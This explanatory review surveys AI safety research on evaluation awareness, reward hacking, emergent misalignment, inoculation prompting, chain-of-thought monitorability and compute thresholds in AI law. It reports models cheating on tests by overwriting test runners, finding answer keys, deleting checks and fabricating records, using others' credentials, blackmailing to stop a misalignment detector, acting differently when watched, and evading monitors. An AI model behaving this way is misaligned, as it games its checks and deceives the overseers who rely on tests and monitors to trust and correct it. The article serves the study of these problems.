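More tests of the same kind cannot distinguish a model that deceives people 5% of the time everywhere from one that does so 5% of the time in tests but at a different rate in ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that even averaging over both tests and use can hide the gap. If the two count equally, a model that always shows a behaviour in tests and never in use has the same average as one that shows it half the time in both.

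They therefore propose matching the wording of a safety claim to the evidence:

- "The model can do this" survives, because the testers saw it happen.
- "The model does this in 5% of cases" should be restricted to the test conditions, unless someone has measured the gap.
- "The model does this in less than 10% of real cases" has to be withdrawn if tests seem to suppress the behaviour by more than the margin.
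- If nobody can build a realistic version of ordinary use to compare with the test, any claim about use remains undetermined.

These rules apply whether or not the model is aware of anything. The UK's AI Security Institute found a 24-point difference in how much models flattered users, depending on whether users phrased their message as a question. A test that used only questions would be misleading in the same way.

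### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

A language model can recognise a safety test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing what it does. The test is misleading only if recognising it changes the model's behaviour. This change is harder to measure than whether the model recognises or mentions the test, because researchers have to know what the model would have done if it had not recognised the test.

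Researchers check whether a model recognises a test by asking it afterwards or by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They check whether it mentions a possible test by having another model search its written reasoning for remarks such as "this could be a test".

Different measures of whether a model recognises tests can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports the AI Security Institute's comparison of two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5% of the time. But the share of runs in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who read only the models' reasoning would have concluded that awareness had fallen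 by about four fifths.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar mismatch in six models whose parameters anyone can download. Probes distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six, with an AUC above 0.7. Yet at most about 6% of each model's answers showed even a weak sign of awareness, and most of those answers were not responses to the prompts that the probe rated as most test-like.

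Outsiders may see even less, because companies often publish only a summary of a model's reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports an experiment in which clear signs of awareness appeared in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning but only 2.6% of the summaries.

### Editing a model's reasoning

Some of the best evidence that awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour comes from work published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by an Apollo researcher, describes the results. In one experimental reinforcement learning run, the rate at which the model showed this awareness in its reasoning rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one.

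The researchers then edited the reasoning. The model took more covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they removed remarks about being tested, and fewer when they inserted such remarks copied from its other transcripts. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers chose which reasoning to edit. The effect was partial, and Hobbhahn suggests this may be because removing the visible remarks leaves some awareness in place, or because the model has several aims at once.

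OpenAI and Apollo had also trained models not to act covertly. The training reduced covert actions in tests, but it also at least doubled evaluation awareness, even though they had filtered out training examples that mentioned a test. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognising tests more often. Under Vishwarupe and colleagues' rules, the results support the claim that training reduced covert actions in these tests, but not that it reduced them as much in actual use.

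Anthropic's researchers found something similar when they weakened the internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that respond to fake or suspicious content. The model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. However, weakening these features might have affected its behaviour directly, and not just by making it less aware of being tested.

### Eight experiments on 37 models

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, with eight experiments on up to 37 freely downloadable models. In one experiment, 37 models read conversations and judged whether each came from a test or from real use, and 24 did better than chance. The best model had an AUC of 0.714 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.819 for people. Training a model to follow instructions raised its AUC by 0.05 to 0.17, while making it ten times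 larger raised it by about 0.07.

Much of the models' ability to recognise tests was sensitivity to format. Tests often look like exam questions, unlike most real requests, so the researchers used prompts that mixed the two, including real requests laid out like benchmark questions. The best AUC fell to 0.622, and several models that had previously done well did no better than chance.

Another experiment gave 35 models harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. They complied with 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, which fits the worry that models behave better in tests. But they complied with even fewer, 12.2%, when told that the situation was real. Perhaps any reminder that the answer matters makes these models more careful.

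Nayan and colleagues pushed the internal activity of one 8-billion-parameter model towards its pattern for real use, and the model became safer. When they pushed the activity towards the pattern for tests, the model complied with more harmful requests. These results do not support, as a general rule, their conclusion that benchmark scores are optimistic upper bounds on safety.

Of 15 correlations between pairs of awareness measures, only one was statistically significant: models that were better at spotting tests changed their answers less when the wording of a harmful request changed. A company that reports a single awareness figure therefore tells readers little about other kinds of awareness. Most of the models had fewer than 14 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size in the models that companies now sell.

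### Why the findings conflict

Knecht and colleagues (2026) tried much the same edit as OpenAI and Apollo on open-weight reasoning models. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Knecht's team found that inserting or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the models' answers. This result deserves as much weight as the earlier one, since it also comes from an intervention and others can check the models.

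One possible explanation is that the remarks themselves have little effect in these models. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They found the units whose activity changes when the model remarks on being tested, and held those units at their usual level for other text. The remarks nearly stopped, and the model refused fewer harmful requests.

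Refusals also fell on questions where the model had made no such remark, from 56.5% to 46.4%. Holding randomly chosen units steady lowered refusals only to 54.5%. Feng and colleagues estimate that the missing remarks explain 4% to 10% of the overall fall, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. About half of the fall happened because the same units directly make the model more likely to refuse. Unspoken awareness could explain at most the remaining 39% to 47%.

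If other models work like this, editing the text will show little effect, as Knecht and colleagues found, while altering internal activity will exaggerate the effect of awareness. That would weaken the evidence from Sonnet 4.5. But it cannot explain why OpenAI and Apollo got a clear effect by editing text alone. OpenAI and Apollo used models with different training and measured covert actions instead of answers to questions.

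A model's behaviour may depend more on what it thinks a test is for than on whether it recognises the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that the model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its abilities than when it thought the user was testing its limits. Averaging two such opposite effects could make it look as if recognising a test had no effect.

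OpenAI has seen models score lower on a safety test because they guessed wrong about the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published on 3 November, which tested whether six models heed warnings and compared the results with their behaviour in similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs and in 5% to 24% of real cases.

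When the model correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of runs. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the text, it succeeded in only 22.8%, presumably because it took the warning for a trap. The test and real cases were only approximately matched, and harder cases may have caused both the wrong guesses and the failures. Still, the test made the models look less safe than they were, which is the opposite of what people usually fear.

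The effect can also change from one version of a model to the next. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task that invited cheating, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line lowered the share of runs with cheating from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1 and from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison rests on one task. If the result holds up, small effects found in older models would be weak evidence about newer ones.

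Overall, the evidence shows that awareness of being tested can substantially change some models' safety results, but not that models generally look safer in tests than they are.

### Awareness that a model never mentions

Researchers often try to correct for a model's awareness of being tested by excluding the runs in which it mentions the test. This fails if the model also recognises tests without saying so. Suppose that in 1,000 test runs a model mentions the test 200 times and misbehaves in 4 of those runs, or 2%. In the other 800 runs it misbehaves 64 times, or 8%, which looks like the rate for a model that suspects nothing. But if it silently recognised the test in half of the 800 runs, and misbehaved in 2% of those, then it misbehaved in 56 of the remaining 400, or 14%.

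Donnelly and colleagues tested whether researchers could detect when a model recognises a test without saying so. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and to leave any mention of tests out of its reasoning. They then tried three kinds of interpretability tool on the model's internal activity to see whether any could predict the sign before it appeared.

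None of the three tools did so reliably. The strongest version of each had a median AUC of 0.63 to 0.72 (guessing gives 0.5) across four sets of prompts, measured at the point in the text where the tools worked best. On one set, all three were close to guessing.

But the coded sign was an imperfect label. The model used it on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5% of the harmful requests in a standard safety test. It had mostly learned to mark anything that looked like an exam question, whereas safety testers worry more about a model that suspects someone is probing its intentions. The experiment gives good reason to distrust present tools, but it is weaker evidence on whether they would catch that kind of suspicion.

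Anthropic now reports a measure of test awareness that does not rely on the model's own statements. A reviewer with interpretability tools examines each transcript from Anthropic's behavioural tests, and a judge scores how much awareness of being tested shaped the model's behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at or above the threshold for awareness affecting a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

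That post objects that the company says almost nothing about how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. The objection is strong, because a reader needs to know whether the model behaved better or worse in those 43% of transcripts before adjusting any other figure in the report. The 43% is itself uncertain if the tools are as unreliable as Donnelly and colleagues found.

According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its own risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. The company adds that a model could deliberately underperform in a test of dangerous abilities. Heidari and colleagues mention a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

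Training a model to stop making such remarks would remove the evidence that it recognises tests, but the model might still recognise them. Hobbhahn worries that every proposed remedy could have the same effect.

### Three time horizons for one model

Models can also cheat on tests of what they can do. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In some runs the model exploited flaws in the test environment to learn about hidden tests, and in one task it extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

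The result depended on how METR scored these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it never did. Excluding it seems fairer but left little data, because the model had cheated on several of the long tasks that are most informative about the time horizon.

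METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. That may well be right, but METR based it on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, with little contribution from its own test.

A model can cheat on a test without recognising it as one, since it may exploit any flaw that helps it finish a task, but cheating and awareness sometimes occur together. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, working on a test of web research called BrowseComp, had inferred from the style of the questions that it was in a benchmark. It worked out which one, found the answer key and used it. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that a user's ordinary question has no answer key, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model would research such a question for someone.

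METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI had caught and reported incidents inside the company. If a later model appeared much better behaved, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an outside test before release cannot settle whether it had, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Testing on real conversations

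One remedy is to build the test from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast how often each would occur after release. Once the model was released, they checked the forecast by running the same grader on its real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

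In these simulations, the model showed evaluation awareness about as often as in real use and far less often than in traditional tests. Where the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the simulations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which used prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time on the same categories, barely better than chance.

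Predicting the actual rates was harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Its worst error was on a form of cheating with a calculator tool, which it predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations but which occurred in 35.2.

Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that worked differently. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect copy of the environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

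Such a test is also harder to make realistic when the model uses tools, because the tester has to simulate the results of searching files or running programs. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in these results can reveal the test, even in a conversation that began as a real one. A simulation that one generation of models takes for real may look artificial to the next. The scenario also has to be plausible to the model. Apollo had to rewrite one test because the model did not believe that the successor described in it could exist.

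*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* suggests that testers may be focusing on the wrong details. In its experiments with open models, the models' awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the surrounding scenario was.

Real conversations are also a poor place to look for rare dangers. If a model does something catastrophic once in a million conversations, a random sample of 100,000 will miss it about 90% of the time. Companies therefore still need staged tests that put a model under unusual pressure, and those are the tests it is most likely to recognise. OpenAI also uses AI agents with large amounts of computing power to search for failures. According to Infobae, these agents have found models using other people's credentials to complete tasks, deleting checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. These findings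 show that a model can do such things, but not how often it will.

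## Training rewards that teach an AI model more than was intended

A model that deletes a check to finish its task may have learned to do this in training because a similar shortcut earned it a high score. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior the automated grader scores highly, including behavior it scores highly by mistake, so the grader changes the model as well as measuring it.

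### How a flawed test rewards a shortcut

Suppose a model has to write a program that merges two sorted lists. The grader runs the program on three examples and gives full marks if it finishes without an error. The model can earn full marks by solving the problem, but it can also write a program that recognises the three examples and returns stored answers, or one that quits before the grader compares anything. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, as the last two programs do.

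Suppose the model initially takes a shortcut in 1% of its attempts. Shortcuts always pass, while its honest attempts pass 30% of the time. Of 1,000 attempts, 10 shortcuts and 297 honest attempts pass, so shortcuts make up 3.3% of the successes. If each round of attempts resembles the previous round's successes, the share of shortcuts rises to 55% after four rounds and 98% after seven. Selection spreads shortcuts, as it spreads resistance in bollworms, even if the model doesn't intend anything.

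In real training the honest programs would also improve, and a developer who noticed the problem would fix the test, though fixes can fail. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) wrote many tests that their model could not overwrite or answer from memory, but the model learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

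### From cheating on code to wider misalignment

Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* examines what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about possible ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks from Claude's development. They tested whether it would do things the training had not covered, such as sabotage safety research, cooperate with hackers or frame a colleague.

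The model became worse on all of these tests. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that misbehaviour rose sharply when the model learned to hack. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, broad misbehaviour that results from narrow training. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* describes a test in which a hacking group secretly offered to free the model from its constraints if it built them a way into a customer database. The model refused, but its reasoning shows it weighed the lost opportunity against the risk of getting caught.

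Two later projects tried to produce the effect in models that anyone can download. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four such models at the UK's AI Security Institute. When the prompt described the hacks, all four learned to use them under most training settings. Wider misalignment was much less consistent. In the most misaligned of these runs, the models misbehaved an average of 4% to 6% of the time across the tests.

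The average rate of misbehaviour was higher, at 12.8%, in one run where a small model had learned about the hacks from invented documents instead of the prompt. Nearly all of that came from one test, in which the model works as a trading assistant and can get its own programme expanded by falsely accusing a human colleague of a violation. It did so 65% of the time, but misbehaved in at most 5.5% of cases on the other tests. In the largest model, misalignment fell after the documents and the prompt were used together.

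Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misalignment. They trained two large models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, on a more varied set of coding tasks and did not tell them about any hacks. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. On Anthropic's six tests, both models' misalignment scores stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training.

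Both models do become broadly misaligned when researchers train them directly on examples of bad behaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that varied tasks taught the models a collection of tricks instead of a general disposition to cheat. They also suspect that invented documents about reward hacking may lead a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait that goes with a malicious character. They acknowledge that their training may simply have been too weak.

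A commenter on their post claims that several earlier attempts to produce the effect failed and went unpublished. If so, the published studies make the effect look more common than it is. Anthropic's study shows that reward hacking can spread to other behaviour, but it often doesn't, and nobody yet knows which features of the training determine whether it does.

### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

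Anthropic found three ways to reduce the wider misalignment: preventing the hacking, giving the model more varied safety training, and *inoculation prompting*. Inoculation prompting keeps the flawed test but changes the instructions during training to permit or even request the shortcut. Developers leave these instructions out when they deploy the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated the idea on a harmless example. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. They then added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the same training examples. A model trained on these examples answered in English when tested without the instruction, though still often in capitals.

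They did the same with models that become broadly misaligned after training on insecure computer code. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples nearly removed the broad misalignment, although the models still learned to write insecure code. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, used instructions that described the coding shortcut more directly, such as asking for code that works only on the provided test case. They recommend choosing the instruction that best brings out the unwanted behaviour in the model before training.

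The experiments above trained models on fixed examples. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested the method in reinforcement learning, using the open model Llama-3.3-70B. The model received 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and was told about two shortcuts. One version of the instructions asked it to cheat whenever it could, because this would help the developers understand their tests, and described cheating as "helpful, aligned behavior in this case". Models trained with such permission still learned to cheat, but they scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat.

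### Why permission might change the lesson

If a teacher forbids dictionaries and a pupil gets top marks by hiding one under the desk, the pupil learns that breaking rules works. If the teacher allows dictionaries, the pupil can look up the same words and learn only that dictionaries are useful. The proposed explanation of inoculation is that a model similarly learns something about what kind of assistant it is, depending on whether its successful behaviour broke a rule.

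A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a model begins with a 99% weight on an honest character and 1% on a dishonest one. Without permission to cheat, the honest character cheats 1% of the time and the dishonest one 50%. If the model updated by Bayes' rule, rewarding one act of cheating would raise the weight on the dishonest character to about 34%. With permission, both characters might cheat 90% of the time, so rewarding the same act would leave the weight at 1%.

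Tan and colleagues offer a related explanation based on surprise. Training changes a model more when the model gave a low probability to the example it is trained to imitate. In the simplest case, with two possible answers, the push towards the right one is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without an instruction to do so and 95% of the time with one, then 1 − p is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it. Because the instruction already produces the Spanish, training puts little pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

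The content of the instruction seems to matter. When Tan and colleagues used a similarly worded sentence that did not mention the flaws in the code, the broad misalignment remained. But inoculation may partly confine the misbehaviour to certain prompts instead of removing it. Some inoculated models still gave misaligned answers when a later prompt told them that they write insecure code. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) similarly describes the method as moving the triggers for harmful behaviour outside the situations in which people normally use the model.

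Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse by telling their models, partway through training, that reward hacking was unsafe, unacceptable and a sign of a broken model. If breaking a rule is what spreads misalignment, this warning should have increased it. The models briefly hacked less, then resumed, and their misalignment scores hardly changed. However, the warning never appeared in their reasoning, so they may have learned to ignore it. The result shows that breaking an explicit rule is not enough to cause wider misalignment, though it may still contribute in models that are prone to it.

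Evidence for the remedy is mixed too. In the AI Security Institute's experiments, asking the model to hack gave the highest average misalignment, the opposite of Anthropic's result. Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that their low misalignment rates and wide error bars make this hard to interpret. Jose and Stastny's experiment is better evidence because they repeated the training five times under each condition, but it covers only one model and one set of problems.

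### A belief that did not protect the model

Inoculation prompting works only if the developer controls the instructions during training. Jose and Stastny tested whether a model could learn beforehand that reward hacking is permitted and carry that into later training. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix faults in their tests, mixed with an equal number of ordinary documents. They then ran the same reinforcement learning as before, without the permission in the prompt.

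The model seemed to have accepted a favourable view of reward hacking. It expressed this view when asked and maintained it much more often than the original model, even after a prompt warned that its training had included something false or another model argued against the view for four turns. It also judged its own cheating more favourably.

But a model that had read the documents became more misaligned than one that had not. Jose and Stastny combined ten measures of misalignment into a score from 0 to 1. After learning to cheat, the models that had read the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, and those that had not scored 0.25 to 0.36. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

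One of the ten measures should be considered separately because the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, raised its failure rate from about zero to about 90%. In that test, the model learns that its company is about to install a system for detecting misaligned AI, and it can use blackmail to stop this. On the other nine measures, learning to cheat raised the score about four times as much in the model that had read the documents, which were supposed to protect it (from 0.298 to 0.432), as in the model that had not (from 0.265 to 0.298).

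Jose and Stastny think it is easier to teach a model a new association than to override one from pretraining. In a second experiment, they trained Llama on 19,000 documents linking reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an act right or wrong. Learning to cheat then made the model more consequentialist, which it had not done to the original model without the documents. Llama had no earlier association between cheating and consequentialism to override, whereas it probably already associated cheating with bad character.

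The documents may also have permitted something slightly different from what the reinforcement learning rewarded. The sample document that Jose and Stastny publish praises AI systems that find loopholes and tell their developers about them, but the model earned its reward whether or not it told anyone. A model could approve of reporting loopholes and still treat quietly using one as cheating. Jose and Stastny accept that documents about the specific hacks, or a much larger number of documents, might have worked better.

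Even so, the model's answers about reward hacking were a poor guide to how it would respond to later training. A developer who only interviewed it would have concluded that the documents had worked. To find out whether a change of belief protects a model, a developer can put a copy through the later training and then test its behavior. Similarly, Jose and Stastny cite work at OpenAI in which the benefits of documents about well-behaved AI often disappeared in more realistic tests or after further training.

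Documents about what a grader rewards still had a large effect on whether o3 kept its promises. Those documents indicated which of two actions would score well, while Jose and Stastny's documents had to change what an action implied about the model's character.

### Keeping the monitor out of the training signal

Developers can also watch for reward hacking by having people or other AI models read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines *monitorability* as how well a monitor can predict relevant properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model is deceiving someone. Training can make this reasoning less informative.

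One response is to separate grading from monitoring. OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 recommend hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the guidelines, developers should also clean up faulty training tasks, avoid rewarding hacks and penalise attempts to exploit a test. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how companies later use the model.

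Whether the monitor stays separate from grading depends on what developers do when it raises an alarm. They can repair the faulty test or stop the run, as OpenAI recommends for dangerous actions. If they lower the model's score because of what the monitor read, they are using the monitor as another grader.

The rule is also easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's discovery that graders had seen the reasoning during some of its recent models' training. OpenAI concluded that this had not damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed.

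Separation alone may not be enough as models improve. OpenAI's earlier tests suggested that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did little harm to monitorability. But TNW (September 2026) reported that when GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, tried to evade oversight, its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI now measures monitorability during training and again before release (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). It has also published many of its tests so that other companies can use them.

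### Training a model to be easier to monitor

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to improve monitorability directly, without asking a monitor to score anything. Their method rewards reasoning that helps a reader predict the model's answer. In mathematical terms, it raises the mutual information

I(O; Z | X),

where X is the prompt, Z the reasoning and O the answer. This measures how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer, for someone who already knows the prompt.

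To estimate it, they have the model respond to the same prompt several times. Suppose there are four responses, and the first answer has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning but only 10% after the reasoning in each of the other three. The average of these four probabilities is 27.5%, and 80% is about 2.9 times that. The reward is the logarithm of this ratio, divided by the length of the answer. If the answer were equally likely after the reasoning in any of the four responses, its own reasoning would provide no specific information about it, and the reward would be zero.

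The method concentrates on the least informative reasoning, so a model cannot do well just by improving responses that were already clear. It also penalises changes in how the model gets from a given piece of reasoning to an answer, which discourages the model from giving its words new meanings that a reader would not know.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less informative. In one model, it recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on the science questions most like its training, but only 24% on a set of competition maths problems. The other two models misbehaved in ways that a monitor often missed.

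| Model | Misbehaved, before and after | Monitor caught, before and after | Misbehaved unnoticed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model that cheats on tests | 86% → 27% | 1% → 37% | 85% → 17% |
| Customer-service model that denies product defects | 56% → 25% | 40% → 93% | 34% → 2% |

The last column is the share of runs with misbehaviour multiplied by the share of those runs that the monitor missed. Both models improved partly because they misbehaved less, which the method does not directly reward. The monitor still missed most of the coding model's remaining cheating. Its false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9% of honest runs, but they reached 20% when Anwar and colleagues left out the second part of the method.

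The method also improved monitoring of a model that nobody had made harder to monitor. On three sets of harmful requests, two AI monitors tried to predict from the model's reasoning whether it would give an unsafe answer. Their accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe cases, was initially between 60% and 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. The method raised it by 3 to 11 percentage points.

In some experiments, the reasoning became about twice as long, which makes a model slower and more expensive to run. The models were smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the researchers had deliberately created the problems in the three damaged models. Anwar and colleagues have not yet shown that the gains would survive further training, or that the method works on problems that arise on their own in stronger models. They also point out that no training objective can rule out a model learning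 to show its reasoning clearly in most cases and hide it in others.

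## Rules for AI companies: compute thresholds and safety commitments

AI laws mostly regulate the companies that train models, and these companies can respond by changing what they build or report. Lawmakers first have to decide which models to cover, preferably before training ends. In the EU and the United States, they have relied on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

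### Why lawmakers count operations

Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before they start training a model, and models trained with more compute have usually been more capable. Regulating models by what they can do would be more direct, but developers often learn this only after they have trained or even released a model, as Belfield points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). A high compute threshold applies only to the few companies that can afford the largest training runs, and complying costs them little compared with training.

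Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand advanced chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would reach that number in 29 days. Developers of models classed as posing systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also put a model below the threshold in this class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

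President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶ operations, above which companies had to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but some states have since adopted the same threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Only those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates, have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and takes effect in January 2027.

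The revenue test exempts small companies from the heavier duties and is hard for large ones to avoid. But revenue is a poor measure of what a company's models can do. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no products yet would also be exempt.

### How a threshold loses its meaning

The European threshold was low from the start. GPT-4 came out more than a year before the AI Act became law, and by Belfield's figure its training took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reports that the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months, and cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶. At that pace, the tenfold increase would offset only about 20 months of growth.

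In February 2026, the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year in an internal note (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had asked for one and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

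A fixed threshold catches more and more ordinary models, but it can also miss capable ones, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the example of a developer that spends $200 million on pretraining a model and $2 million on post-training it. With the techniques behind reasoning models, which appeared around September 2024, the developer could get equal performance by spending only $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. If cost is proportional to the number of operations, a model that used to need 2 × 10²⁶ operations now needs about 2.2 × 10²⁵, which puts it below the American threshold even though it is just as capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation, stresses that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate that varies between benchmarks.

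Another way is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. Suppose the large model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the small one takes 5 × 10²⁴. The small model is below both thresholds, though much of its ability comes from the computation used to train the large one. According to the preamble of the AI Act, developers should count the computation they use to generate training data. That includes producing the large model's answers, but it is less clear whether it should also include training that model, and Epoch AI treats the question as open. If the large model belongs to another company, the developer of the small one may not know how much computation its training took.

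Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) makes it harder to say who is responsible. It can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the original compute. Under SB 53, a developer has to add the compute it uses for fine-tuning to the model's total. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. Few companies that fine-tune a large model use anywhere near that much.

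A model can also do better without further training if it computes for longer before answering. In December 2024, ARC Prize reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on its test of abstract puzzles, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation per puzzle. A threshold for training compute does not account for this improvement.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds imperfect but necessary, since a law has to define whom it covers. They recommend that lawmakers be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its number, and mention a model's user count as another possible measure. The European Commission can already change the number in the EU's threshold without a new law.

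### Whether companies were avoiding the thresholds

All of this would weaken a threshold even if no company were trying to avoid it. A regulator can deal with drift by updating the threshold, but companies that deliberately keep their models just below the old threshold will just keep them below the new one.

GPT-5 looks at first like a case of avoidance. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier generation of GPT used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to continue the trend. Epoch AI estimates that its final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models from other companies also used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, or less than 6 × 10²⁵ operations on Belfield's figure. Companies that wanted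 to stay below 10²⁶ operations would have produced the same pattern.

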